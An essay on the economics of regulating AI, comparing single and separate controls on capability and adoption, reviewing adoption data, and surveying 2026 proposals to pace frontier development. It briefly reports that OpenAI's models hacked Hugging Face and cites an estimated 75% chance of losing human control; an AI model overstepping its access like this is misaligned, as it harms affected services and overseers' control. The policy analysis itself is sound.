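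Tinbergen's count is a minimum, and it assumes that the government knows what its instruments do. Brainard (1967), in *Uncertainty and the effectiveness of policy*, found that a government unsure of its instruments' effects should generally use all of them, even if it has only one target. Tobin compared this to an investor who spreads money over several assets. But every extra instrument needs staff and coordination with the rest, so a government with few experts might do better running one control well than five badly.

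### Two uses of AI under one dial

An invented example shows how much a second control can add. At full speed, use A of AI brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 2, while use B brings a benefit of 10 and a harm of 16. A government with one control must run both at the same speed *s*, between 0 and 1. It gains 8*s* from A and loses 6*s* on B, for a net gain of 2*s*, which is at most 2. With separate controls, it can run A at full speed and stop B, for a net gain of 8.

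Now suppose the controls are coupled, so that if the government allows A, a share *k* of B goes ahead too. As before, *k* is the spillover, but here it is permission that spills over rather than restriction. The total is then 8 − 6*k*, and the second control adds (8 − 6*k*) − 2 = 6(1 − *k*).

| Controls | Gain from A | Gain from B | Total | Added by the second control |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One dial at full speed | 8 | −6 | 2 | – |
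| Two controls, no spillover (*k* = 0) | 8 | 0 | 8 | 6 |
| Two controls, half of B follows A (*k* = 0.5) | 8 | −3 | 5 | 3 |
| Two controls, all of B follows A (*k* = 1) | 8 | −6 | 2 | 0 |

The second control is worthless only when *k* = 1. If it costs 1 to run, say in inspectors' salaries, it pays for itself when *k* is below five-sixths. A supporter of the one-dial view therefore has to show that the spillover is very large or the stakes are small, not just that some spillover exists.

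One control is also enough if the government wants the same speed for both uses. If both harms are 2, each use produces a net gain of 8 at full speed, and the total is 16 with one control or two. The harms don't have to be equal. If B's harm were 9, B would still produce a net gain of 1 at full speed, so the government would still want full speed for both.

In these examples harm rises in proportion to speed, so the best setting for each use is either zero or full speed. When harm rises faster than speed, a single dial forces a compromise. Suppose the benefit of each use is 10*s*, where *s* is speed and 1 is full speed, and the harm is 5*s*² for A and 20*s*² for B. A does best at full speed and B at a quarter of full speed, for a total net benefit of 6.25. The best setting for a single dial is 0.4, which is too slow for A and too fast for B, and gives a total of 4.

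### Adoption across many sectors

Real governments don't know the harms in advance. Acemoglu and Lensman (2024), in *Regulating Transformative Technologies*, model an economy with many sectors, each of which can keep an old technology or switch to a new one that improves faster. The new technology may turn out to have harmful uses, an outcome they call a disaster. If it happens, every sector using the new technology suffers damage, and some can't switch back. For instance, secondary schools might be unable to get rid of chatbots even after it became clear that students were learning less.

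A sector should switch as soon as

gain from switching now > *μ* × *λ* × *η* × loss from being stuck.

Here *μ* is the current probability that a disaster is coming at all, *λ* is the yearly rate at which it would arrive if so, and *η* is the probability that the sector couldn't switch back. The loss from being stuck is the damage plus the output the old technology would have provided, minus what the new technology still produces.

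Both sides of the inequality change with time. The gain from switching rises as the new technology pulls ahead, and each year without a disaster makes it less likely that one is coming. In Acemoglu and Lensman's numerical example, *μ* starts at 20%, and a disaster, if one is coming, takes 20 years on average to arrive. By Bayes' rule, *μ* falls to about 8% after 20 quiet years and about 3% after 40. Adoption is gradual because a sector that hasn't switched can't get stuck with the new technology. The sectors where a disaster would do least damage switch first, and the others follow as confidence grows.

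In the example, full adoption takes about 40 years if the new technology grows 0.6 percentage points a year faster than the old one, and almost 60 years if it grows 1.8 points faster. Acemoglu and Lensman stress that nobody knows the true values, so the direction of the effect matters more than the dates. Faster growth slows adoption because the damage the technology could do grows with its abilities, and because most of the benefit then lies far in the future, so a short delay gives up relatively little of it. This result depends on large damages. In sectors where the new technology would still produce more than it destroyed after a disaster, faster growth is a reason to adopt sooner.

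The government in this model can control adoption but not how fast capabilities grow. When the possible damages are large, it should eventually respond to faster capability growth by slowing adoption. A single control that sped up both would then speed up adoption when the government should be slowing it.

Private firms switch too early, because each bears only part of the damage it might cause. A separate tax for each sector, equal to the expected damage that its firms don't bear, would correct this. But setting these taxes requires detailed information, so it matters whether a government could use one tax rate for every sector instead.

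A common tax is better than a common speed because firms respond differently to the tax. Acemoglu and Lensman prove that, if sectors differ only in their damages, one tax is enough provided that the sectors rank in the same order by damage to firms as by damage to society. A common tax can delay adoption everywhere, but the firms that bear the least damage will still switch first.

The two invented uses of AI show why the order matters. Suppose each owner bears half the harm, which is 1 of 2 for A and 8 of 16 for B. Their private gains are then 9 and 2. A tax of 3 on each stops B and leaves A running, and society gains 8, as much as it would with two controls. The tax only moves money from the owner to the government. Now suppose A's owner bears the whole harm of 2 and B's owner bears none. The private gains are then 8 and 10, so if the same tax applies to both, any tax high enough to stop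 B also stops A. The best the government can do is leave both running, which gives society a gain of 2.

That second case is quite possible for AI. Acemoglu and Lensman give the example of disinformation on social media, which could be disastrous for democracy and profitable for the platforms. For such cases they propose a regulatory sandbox, in which the less dangerous sectors choose freely and the most dangerous ones must wait until a set date. In their model, some version of this sandbox is always better than no regulation, and combining it with a common tax is better still. The regulator needs to know roughly which sectors are most dangerous, but it doesn't need an exact figure for each.

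These results assume that society is neutral about risk and that regulators can't prevent misuse by other means. If regulators could, faster adoption might be best. Acemoglu and Lensman also assume that people learn about the danger at the same rate whether or not anyone uses the technology. Changing this assumption can reverse the case for delay.

### Learning about harm from use

In *How Learning About Harms Impacts the Optimal Rate of Artificial Intelligence Adoption*, Gans (2024) calls this kind of learning "lab learning" and compares it with learning by doing, where society discovers harms only when people use AI. In his two-period model, if AI is harmful, the chance of finding out during the first period equals the share of society that has adopted it, so universal adoption is certain to reveal whether AI is harmful.

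Suppose that full adoption brings a benefit of 1 in each period, that AI does damage of 4 in each period if it is harmful, and that the second period counts for 0.9 times as much as the first. (These numbers are also invented.) A planner who expected to learn nothing would adopt AI only if the probability of harm were below 25%. A planner who puts the probability at 35% expects 1 − 1.4 = −0.4 in the first period. But if she adopts, she will know by the second period whether AI is harmful. She can then stop using it if it is, and she gains 1 if it is harmless, which has a probability of 65%. The second period is therefore worth 0.9 × 0.65 = 0.585, which makes the total 0.185, so she should adopt at once.

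She should adopt if the probability of harm is below (1 + *β*)*b* / (*d* + *βb*), where *b* is the benefit, *d* is the damage and *β* is the weight on the second period. Here that threshold is about 39%. Gans's January 2024 manuscript has a minus sign in the denominator, but the plus sign follows from his payoffs.

This reasoning assumes that she can stop. If adoption is irreversible, learning by doing leads optimists to adopt less at first and some pessimists to adopt more. With the same numbers, a planner who puts the probability of harm at 20% would adopt fully if there were nothing to learn. Because she can learn, she does best to adopt only about 69% in the first period and wait for news. A planner who puts it at 27% would adopt nothing if she couldn't learn, but because she can, she does best to start with about 45%, since what she learns may justify going further.

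Gans's results for all four cases appear below. "Optimist" means someone who would adopt AI given current beliefs, and "pessimist" means someone who wouldn't.

| How society learns | Effect on early adoption if it is reversible | Effect if it is irreversible |
|---|---|---|
| By using AI | Faster | Slower for an optimist, faster for some pessimists |
| By waiting | None | Slower for an optimist, none for a pessimist |

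Gans concludes that a pause isn't necessarily the cautious choice, since it can postpone the discovery of harm. He presents this as a reply to the Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter, which he describes as a call for a pause on adoption. But the letter asked only for a pause in training, so people could have kept using GPT-4 and learning from its effects. Gans's argument still has some force against the letter, because a training pause would have delayed learning about stronger models, whose harms might be different. The argument is much stronger against a proposal to keep existing AI out of schools or offices until researchers understand it.

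Gans's model has a single adoption rate, but his discussion supports different rates for different fields. Testing before use works well for drugs, medical treatments and building materials, because test results are a good guide to later effects. It works less well where people change their behaviour in response to AI. A social media algorithm may look harmless in a short trial but have wider effects once millions use it. Generative AI may make students' work harder to assess at first but later give them new ways to learn. A regulator who wants to learn quickly could therefore require trials before AI is used in medicine, but rely more on early, reversible use in education.

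Spending on protection also changes the best speed of adoption. Better cybersecurity, for example, lowers the damage AI can do, so there is less to gain from discovering that damage early. When adoption is reversible and people learn by using AI, a government that invests heavily in limiting harm has less reason to adopt AI quickly. If people learn by waiting and adoption is irreversible, the same investment is a reason to adopt faster.

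Gans's model has a single planner and no competing firms. He considers job losses, misinformation and cyberattacks, which are harms a society can recover from. Learning by doing does not help with a disaster that leaves nobody able to respond, so the model gives no reason to hurry towards AI systems that might cause one.

### Speed limits

*Technology Speed Limits* (Koh and Sanguanmoo, 2026) includes both learning by doing and learning by waiting in one model. A single firm chooses the level of a technology at each date, and every increase is irreversible. Raising the level brings learning by doing, but risks locking in something dangerous. Keeping the level where it is brings learning by waiting, but delays any benefits.

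The two kinds of learning can depend on each other. A firm that reaches a high level early and a firm that stays at a low level for years learn different things. Even if they pool what they know, they may miss a side effect that appears only after a technology has been at a high level for a long time.

The regulator doesn't know how the firm learns or exactly what it wants. She knows only that it is at least as well informed as she is and bolder than society, either because it ignores part of the harm or because it would collect an outsized share of the gains. She could tax the technology, fix a permanent ceiling, or try something more complicated. Koh and Sanguanmoo recommend an adaptive speed limit, which sets a maximum level for each date:

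- At or below the maximum, the firm pays nothing.
- Above it, the penalty is infinite, which amounts to a ban.
- The maximum never falls, and how fast it rises depends on what the regulator has learned so far.

She sets the maximum at the level she would choose if she ran the technology herself, using only her own information.

Their first theorem is that no other scheme of taxes or limits gives society a better worst-case guarantee, across all the ways the firm might learn and all the preferences it might have. The firm may know nothing that the regulator doesn't, so no scheme can guarantee a better result than she would get by running the technology herself. Under the speed limit, the firm can depart from her chosen path only by going slower. Since it is bolder than society, it will slow down only for a reason that is good enough for society too. The result is therefore never worse, on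 average, than if she had been in charge.

The second theorem concerns whether the regulator will keep to her plan. A scheme is time-consistent if she never reaches a point where she would do better to replace the rest of it. When the technology has a finite number of possible levels, the adaptive speed limit is the only time-consistent scheme that gives the best guarantee over both learning and preferences. Some other schemes give the same guarantee but, in effect, reward the firm for reaching the limit. The regulator would later want to cancel those rewards, because a firm that stops early probably has a good reason. Time-consistency matters in politics because a legislature usually can't stop its successors from changing a law.

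Koh and Sanguanmoo define the level of a technology as the extent to which the firm has "deployed or developed" it. If the level means capability, the firm learns by doing when it trains a stronger model and learns by waiting when it studies existing models. If it means deployment, the firm learns by doing when it adds users and learns by waiting when it observes current users. The theorems are the same in both cases, so they support limiting a rate but don't establish whether to limit capability or deployment. The 2026 proposals for legal speed limits on frontier development would limit capability, a choice that needs a separate argument.

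The theorems also don't show that one limit is enough. Their proofs rely on being able to rank any two levels from lower to higher. A very capable AI model with a hundred users and a weak one with a hundred million can't be ranked on a single scale, so a regulator who cares about both capability and use would need an economic model with a separate level for each.

The assumption that the firm is bolder than society fits a developer in a race better than a hospital. If doctors avoid a useful AI system because they fear lawsuits, a maximum on its use has no effect, and the government needs a different tool. The theorems also assume that the regulator can observe the level and enforce a ban. Koh and Sanguanmoo leave open where the limits should be, who should set them and how to enforce them. They don't claim that AI needs a limit yet, and they wrote in June 2026 that the 2023 call for a pause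 looked premature in hindsight.

### Three uses for the same chips

Choices can also be linked because they draw on the same scarce resource. Gan (2026), in *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute*, models a company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. The three shares must add up to 100%, so the company can set only two of them independently. This links the choices much less tightly than a single control would, and less tightly than AI systems might by helping to build their successors.

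The company starts with 50% of its computing power in capability research, 5% in safety research and 45% serving customers. A regulator who wants more safety research can take the computing power from customers, who then get less service while capabilities advance on schedule. Or she can take it from capability research. That slows capability advances and gives safety researchers more time before each one, but customers wait longer for better models and for the chips that capability research will release when it is finished.

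Gan's main scenario covers the 18 months that AI would take, at full speed, to go from automating software engineering to outperforming top human experts at nearly every cognitive task. The assumed chance of a permanent loss of human control during that time is 75%, a judgement rather than a measurement, from the AI Futures Project, a group that has proposed ways to pace AI development. Taking computing power only from customers, and using more of it for safety early on, lowers the chance to 51%. The best rule Gan tested that could also slow capability research lowers it by less than one further percentage point. Slowing research adds almost nothing in this scenario, even though the regulator can control it separately, because taking computing power from customers already achieves nearly all the risk reduction possible within her limit on lost customer service.

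Having enough controls doesn't guarantee that the targets can be met. In *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (Gan, 2026), the regulator promises to keep the monthly risk of catastrophe below a ceiling and to delay no advance by more than 12 months, which allows 30 months in total. Even with all computing power devoted to safety, researchers would need at least 17.2 months to make the final model safe enough to meet the ceiling. If safety research were half as productive as the scenario assumes, they would need more than 34 months, and the regulator couldn't keep both promises however the computing power was divided.

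The finding that the extra computing power for safety can come from customers alone also depends on how the company divides its chips at the start. When capability research already takes a large share, a small cut to it causes less delay. Gan finds that above a share of about 64%, taking computing power from research sacrifices less than taking it from customers, even if customers could use every chip released at the end. One frontier company's 2026 accounts show that at least 73% of its spending on computing power went to uses other than serving paying customers. If most of that goes to capability research, a regulator who could take computing power only from customers would be choosing the option that sacrifices more.

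## Capability and adoption measured separately

In *AI as Normal Technology*, an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor predict that hospitals and firms will take decades to adopt AI, because each of the four stages from invention to diffusion has its own speed limit. If adoption took only weeks, it would hardly matter whether a government slowed capability or adoption. Parts of Narayanan and Kapoor's argument can now be checked against measurements from 2026.

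### Speed limits at each stage

Narayanan and Kapoor's main precedent is electricity. For nearly 40 years after Thomas Edison opened his first central power station, electrification had little visible effect on productivity. Factory owners gained little from electric power until they redesigned whole buildings around production lines, and they also had to hire, train and manage workers differently. Firms had to learn how to do this by experiment. Narayanan and Kapoor expect AI to require similar changes.

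Turning a capability into a product has a different limit, which is how quickly developers can learn from real-world use. AlphaZero, a game-playing program, mastered chess within hours by playing against itself. Self-driving cars also improve through practice, since better software lets them drive in harder conditions and collect more useful data. But that process has taken more than two decades, because developers can't put thousands of unready cars on the road to learn faster. Much of what organisations know is also unwritten, so developers may have to learn it separately in each industry.

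Narayanan and Kapoor expect diffusion to be slow wherever errors are costly. In earlier work they listed about 50 ways in which institutions use machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting which children are at risk of maltreatment. Most relied on simple statistical methods that are decades old, and none used transformers, the design behind large language models. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this mainly to safety, since nobody can test a complex model in every situation in which it will be used. Agencies may also have little to gain from replacing a simple formula if it predicts almost as well as a complex model from a few facts about a person.

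### Epic's sepsis tool

One example of a serious error comes from a tool made by Epic, a medical records software company. The tool warns hospitals that a patient may be developing sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection, and Epic claimed that it was 76% to 83% accurate. Researchers at the University of Michigan checked it against the records of 38,455 patients, of whom 2,552 had sepsis. The tool raised alerts for 843 of the patients with sepsis and for 6,128 without it (Mind Matters, 2021). It therefore missed two thirds of the cases, and about seven in eight of the patients it flagged did not have sepsis.

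Narayanan and Kapoor trace the failure to one of the model's inputs, whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis. This is an excellent clue in old records but useless as an early warning on a ward, because by then the doctor already suspects sepsis. A later study supports this explanation. According to the University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024), the model did no better than a coin toss when it had only data from before patients received tests or treatment.

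Epic disputed the first study. Pew Charitable Trusts' *Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Health Care—but Not Without Human Oversight* reports the company's complaints that the researchers defined sepsis differently and hadn't calibrated the model for their own patients. Calibration might have reduced the false alarms, but it is harder to see how it would have fixed a model that depended on doctors' suspicions.

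The example is good evidence that tests can miss serious errors, but it gives little support to the claim that diffusion is slow where errors can do great harm. Michigan's hospital was using the tool before anyone had published an independent test of it, so caution didn't slow its adoption there. Narayanan and Kapoor say that regulators often enforce the speed limits on diffusion in dangerous fields, and a gap in the rules would explain the tool's early spread. If so, slow diffusion in medicine is partly a policy choice, and governments can't count on it happening by itself.

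### Resilience and later clarifications

Narayanan and Kapoor want governments to concentrate on how people deploy AI. They recommend doing research to reduce uncertainty about AI's effects, and building resilience by spreading defences across society so that it can withstand harm and recover. They oppose drastic measures motivated by fear of uncontrollable superintelligence. They argue that if AI turns out to be a normal technology, these measures will worsen its ordinary problems, such as inequality.

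Many readers of "AI as Normal Technology" took "normal" to mean disappointing, and interest in the essay surged when GPT-5 fell short of expectations in August 2025. In their newsletter of the same name, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor replied that this was a misunderstanding. They expect slow effects even if capabilities keep improving rapidly, so the strength or weakness of one model isn't evidence either way. "Normal" doesn't mean predictable either. The effects of chatbot companions, for example, surprised most observers. They also acknowledged that their whole thesis might be wrong, especially if AI achieved recursive self-improvement.

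A clarification from May 2026 matters more for policy. The writer Derek Thompson had accepted their account of the labour market but thought AI's dangers justified extraordinary restrictions on what companies may release. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?*, they answered that their argument about misuse had never depended on slow diffusion, because an attacker can use a new model to cause harm without first reorganising a firm. The risk depends on whether attackers or defenders gain more from a capability, and on how well society has prepared.

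This distinction is sensible, but it weakens Narayanan and Kapoor's advice to worry less about the speed of capability development. A hospital's ten-year delay in adopting AI does not protect against a criminal who starts using it in a day. Slower capability progress or a delayed release would give defenders more time to prepare. Narayanan and Kapoor partly accept this, since they say that well-run voluntary testing before release could do the same.

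### Capability on the Epoch index

Any single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, therefore combines many of them into the Epoch Capabilities Index. The *Epoch Impact Report 2025* explains that each model needs scores on at least four of more than three dozen benchmarks. The method uses results from models that took several benchmarks to estimate how difficult each benchmark is, then uses those estimates to give every model one capability score. This means a model can get a score even if it never took the same tests as its rivals.

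The scale is arbitrary. As Globaia explains, it fixes Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150, and only the differences between scores are meaningful. A model that scores 150 is therefore not 15% more capable than one that scores 130.

In September 2024 OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through intermediate steps before they answer. Since then the best score has risen by about 14 points a year, while the rate for models without this ability was 6. For comparison, GPT-5 scores about 12 points higher than GPT-4.5. In another analysis, Epoch AI dates the change to April 2024 and finds that progress sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15. Both analyses imply that capability progress roughly doubled in speed. In June 2026 Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 reached 162, plus or minus about three points.

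Narayanan and Kapoor would object to treating this as progress in usefulness. GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10% on the bar exam, but the exam mostly tests memorised knowledge of the law, so the score is weak evidence of how well GPT-4 would prepare a legal filing. They argue that the easier a task is to score, the less it usually resembles professional work. The index is still a reasonable measure of the first stage, which is all a comparison with adoption requires.

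### Trying AI and changing how work gets done

By May 2026, 62% of people in the United States used generative AI at home or at work, according to the Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *How fast are individuals and firms adopting AI and related technologies?*. Worldwide, at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, *International AI Safety Report*, 2026). More than half the population uses AI in some countries, but the share is probably below 10% across much of Africa, Asia and Latin America.

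In these figures, someone who asks a chatbot for a recipe counts the same as someone who uses it all day at work. Narayanan and Kapoor cite an August 2024 survey which found that 40% of American adults used generative AI, but that it was involved in only 0.5% to 3.5% of work hours.

Firms are further behind. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion* finds that 18% of US firms used AI in at least one business function between November 2025 and January 2026. The figure rises to 32% when firms are weighted by number of employees, because large firms adopt more often. It is 50% to 60% among very large firms in information, professional services and finance. Most adopters use AI narrowly. About 57% use it in three functions or fewer, most often sales and marketing, and 66% use it to help with tasks people already do.

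Workers can also use AI when their employer has no plan for it, and some employers adopt AI that their workers don't use directly. A survey of managers may therefore miss a lot of use, but it is probably a better guide to whether a firm has reorganised its work, which few firms seem to have done.

### Two studies of programmers

Generative AI has advanced furthest in programming, so researchers can follow its effects there from one stage of work to the next. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) studied a mid-sized software company with 802 developers. In June 2025 the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling the number of merged pull requests (proposed changes accepted into shared code) per engineer within a year.

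Early adopters at the company were already unusually productive, so simply comparing AI users with non-users would have been misleading. The researchers instead compared each developer's output before and after adopting AI, then subtracted the change over the same months among colleagues whose use of AI had stayed the same. Economists call this a staggered difference-in-differences design, "staggered" because people start at different times.

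Pull requests per active developer more than doubled, from 21.2 a month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026. In the main estimate, AI accounts for a 46% increase, after removing changes that affected everyone in the same month. Developers gained about 12% when they began using AI, and most of the rest came as they used it more. The size of the effect is uncertain because developers chose how heavily to use the tools. Two stricter methods put the average effect of adoption at only 14% to 18%, and neither result is statistically significant.

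The company was about as favourable a site as researchers could find. It set no limit on spending for AI tools, and its monthly bill for the main tool rose from $42 to $856 per developer between July 2025 and April 2026. Adoption still had much less effect on older code. It raised output by 44% in projects that began in 2022 or later and by 12% in earlier ones, but the 12% gain was too small to distinguish from zero. Like the factory owners who electrified old buildings, the developers gained less where they had to fit the new technology into something already built.

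Reviewing became the bottleneck. The number of pull requests tripled while the number of reviewers grew by only half, so each reviewer had about twice as many to handle. As the company relied more on AI for reviewing, the share of pull requests that any human reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that AI reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. Developers didn't have to reverse changes more often, but He and colleagues didn't measure what the extra code achieved.

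Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, followed the work further towards finished products. They combined Microsoft's records of AI use with public activity by more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site where programmers store and share code. They compared each developer who adopted an AI tool with a similarly active developer from the same week one year earlier. Current non-users would have been a less reliable comparison because some were probably using AI privately.

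Autocomplete tools, which suggest code as a developer types, raised the number of commits (saved sets of changes) by 40%. Adding agents that edit code alongside the developer brought the increase to 140%, and adding agents that work alone brought it to 180%. The increase was much smaller at later stages of the work.

| What the researchers counted | Output with all three kinds of tool, as a multiple of output without them |
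|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases | 1.3 |

Demirer and colleagues explain this with a model in which each stage combines the output of the stage before with human effort, such as reviewing code or preparing a release. They estimate that the elasticity of substitution between the two, which measures how easily one can replace the other, is 0.25. Above 1, enough extra code could make up for any shortage of human effort. At 0.25 it can't. Suppose, for illustration, that code *x* and human effort *h* both start at 1 and carry equal weight:

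output = (½*x*⁻³ + ½*h*⁻³)^(−1/3)

Doubling the code raises output by 21%, and even unlimited code raises it by only 26%. Output doubles only if human effort doubles too. Narayanan and Kapoor describe this kind of speed limit, and better AI avoids it only by taking over some of the human work. The company that He and colleagues studied was already doing this with its reviews.

Demirer and colleagues also looked at four app marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's. The number of new apps rose in most of them, but people's total use of new apps in the first three months after launch didn't rise in any. The extra apps may be poor, or people may need longer to find them. The data can't show which, and because they leave out most business software, they also can't show whether customers of a company like the one in the other study received more useful products.

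### ChatGPT's first 100 million users

ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months, years faster than Instagram or Netflix. Epoch AI's *After the ChatGPT Moment* treats this as a clear example of rapid adoption and argues that AI is spreading unusually fast. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* puts adoption at close to 53% of the population within three years, faster than the personal computer or the internet. If that is right, earlier technologies are a poor guide to AI adoption.

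Narayanan and Kapoor reply that deployment is different from diffusion, because a company can offer a new model to hundreds of millions of people overnight, but those people still need time to change how they work. A chatbot is also useful from the first day and costs little to try, whereas a social network is useless until other people join, and a personal computer was expensive. ChatGPT's growth slowed after it reached 100 million users, and a year later it had about 200 million. In 2024, about 12% of American doctors asked a chatbot for a second opinion on a diagnosis, up from 11% the year before.

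Narayanan and Kapoor are right that the first two months reveal little about changes in work. But doubling in a year is hardly slow, and the 700 million weekly users that Bengio and colleagues report suggest that interest lasted well beyond the early enthusiasts. One of Narayanan and Kapoor's own examples also counts against slow diffusion. Almost a year after ChatGPT first offered reasoning models, fewer than 1% of its users chose one on any given day. Then GPT-5 began selecting the reasoning mode automatically, and its use rose dramatically. The earlier low use was largely due to product design rather than slow human habit, and a developer can change the design in one release. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that instant deployment has probably made diffusion slightly faster.

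### How far apart the two have moved

In a rough comparison for the United States, AI capability progress nearly doubled in speed while growth in generative AI users slowed by almost half. The share of adults using generative AI rose from near zero in November 2022, when OpenAI launched ChatGPT, to 40% in August 2024, or about 23 percentage points a year. Over the next 21 months, it rose to 62%, or about 13 points a year. Over roughly the same two periods, progress on Epoch's capability index sped up from about 8 points a year to about 15.

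The comparison has weaknesses. The two adoption figures may come from surveys that asked different questions, and growth must eventually slow as fewer people remain who haven't tried AI. Existing users may also have started using it for more of their work. Even so, use did not follow capability with the short, steady lag we would expect if a single dial controlled both.

Capability and adoption are not independent. Demirer and colleagues find larger effects with each generation of coding tools, and the effects follow the timing of major model launches. A study by He and colleagues finds no extra gain for AI users after any of three new models, but by the last launch only 36 developers were working without AI, too few for a precise comparison. Better models probably increase finished software, but by much less than they increase coding. On GitHub, the percentage increase in releases was about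 a sixth of that in commits.

Experts disagree about whether use will catch up with capability, and the answer affects when governments should act. Bengio and colleagues call this an "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may lock in rules that don't work, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. Bengio and colleagues consider it plausible that capability progress will slow, continue at its current rate or accelerate dramatically by 2030. If it slows, organisations will have time to catch up and regulators can learn from what happens. If AI speeds up its own development and takes over the human work that now limits its use, the delay between capability and use could shrink quickly, and rules made only after evidence of harm would come too late.

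All of these measurements come from years when no government limited how capable frontier models could become, so they can't show directly what a limit would do to adoption. They show that faster capability progress doesn't necessarily bring proportionately faster adoption, and they suggest that ordinary users would still have plenty to gain from existing models under a limit. Only 18% of US firms were using AI in any business function at the start of 2026, so adoption could grow for years even if frontier models stopped improving.

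## The 2026 proposals to slow frontier development

If people can keep finding new uses for existing AI models, they might lose fairly little from slower frontier development. Between July and November 2026, employees of AI companies, outside researchers and the head of one leading company all published proposals for slowing it. They mostly called this pacing, to distinguish it from a pause, but they disagreed about what to limit, who should enforce the limit and whether to begin now.

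### A letter from AI company employees

The first proposal was an open letter from people who work on AI models. In *1,134 AI staff ask the US for a way to pace AI*, Stan (2026) counted 1,134 signers on 28 July, including staff of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. *Pacing the Frontier* (2026) now lists 1,171, including Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist.

The signers wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, after which capabilities might advance too fast for anyone to understand or control. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and nobody has the technical or political means to slow everyone down together. The signers asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those means.

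They did not ask anyone to slow down yet, but ABC11's *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026), a republished CNN story, reported that they had urged the government to slow the pace of development. This is a small example of what Tyler Cowen feared about blunt messages, since within a day a request for the option to slow down was reported as a demand to do so. Stan's headline kept the distinction, so the qualified message did reach some readers.

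"Slower" is also unclear without a baseline. Dean Ball, who signed the letter, wrote in the exchange Mowshowitz collected that he has in mind a temporary slowdown, with progress still much faster than it is today. He wants AI to advance more slowly than it otherwise might with automated research.

### The AI Futures Project's four options

A week after the letter, the AI Futures Project tried to work out what the US government could actually do. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *How to pace the US frontier*, described four options:

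1. **Temporary pause.** Companies stop improving frontier models, including models they keep to themselves. The government could enforce this by making them spend all their computing power on outside customers.
2. **Minimum shares of computing power.** Companies devote, for example, at least 70% to customers and 25% to safety research that they publish. That leaves 5% for improving capabilities.
3. **Limits on AI that does AI research.** Companies may not use their newest models to develop the next ones.
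4. **Risk ceiling.** Outside assessors estimate each company's risk of causing a catastrophe, and the government sets a maximum.

Lifland and colleagues would start with the simplest measure and move to harder ones as the government gained experience. They are confident that aggressive pacing would be right once AI reaches what they call Automated Coder, the point at which a company would rather fire all its human software engineers than stop using AI. Their median estimates for when this will happen range from 2027 to 2030. They disagree about whether to pace aggressively before then, but all support a moderate trial now.

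### Amodei's two essays

In September, Amodei explained why he had come to support slowing down. He thinks the idea made little sense in 2023, because nobody could have made good use of the extra time. Models were too weak to act coherently as agents or to deceive people in any significant way. He compares studying their risks to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Researchers can learn much more from current models, and he thinks an extra year or two of work on making AI systems behave as intended could greatly reduce the danger. He decided to act now because AI had begun to speed up its own development and because OpenAI's models had hacked Hugging Face that summer.

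He proposed three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators, such as the research organisation METR, continuing access similar to an employee's.
2. Frontier companies in democracies agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where the law makes such agreements difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of verifying compliance.

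Anthropic committed to admitting evaluators immediately. Evaluators can check whether a company that promises to slow down has done so, but they don't slow development themselves. A slowdown would come from agreements between companies and between governments, which Anthropic can't make alone.

Altman replied that he agreed "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would give evaluators the same kind of access, but he made no commitment about speed. *Pacing the frontier* (Reece, 2026) called the agreement "big" because the two men rarely agree. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) reports that Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX also develops frontier models, responded favourably too.

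On 30 November, Amodei followed with an outline for legislation. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, sets out its five principles, which amount to this:

1. Companies assess the risks whenever they start to train a frontier model or to use one internally, and they disclose serious incidents.
2. Government agencies, or organisations they license, test frontier models. The government can block a release, a training run or internal use that poses an unacceptable risk to the public.
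3. Every frontier company gives embedded evaluators roughly the access an employee has.
4. A company waits for a set period before using a much stronger model to improve later ones.
5. The law moderates how fast capabilities advance across the industry.

In June, Amodei wanted the government to be able to block a model's deployment. By November, he wanted the government to be able to block training too. This goes considerably further, because a company barred only from releasing a dangerous model could still build it and use it internally.

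Amodei also wants federal law to set a minimum that states can exceed, and he doesn't want compliance to protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, agrees with both conditions for frontier models, but would let federal law override state law on more ordinary matters such as deepfakes and content labels.

Anthropic meanwhile postponed training its next model from November to January, to improve its own security and the model's behaviour. This may have barely delayed dangerous capabilities. Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, estimates that a six-week delay in one large training run delays them by only two or three days, though he suspects the true effect is slightly larger. Anthropic's researchers kept working in the meantime, so they could still find better methods to use in the run.

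The table shows what each document would change on the five axes.

| Document | Capability pace | Release | Adoption | Safety requirements | Sector rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Employees' letter, July | Tools for slowing it later | No change | No change | No change | No change |
| AI Futures Project, August | Slower | No direct change | More computing power for customers, in some options | Risk ceiling, in one option | No change |
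| Amodei, September | Slower, by agreement | No direct change | No change | Outside evaluators and common standards | No change |
| Amodei, November | Slower, by law | Government can block a model | No change | Risk assessments, testing and evaluators | No change |

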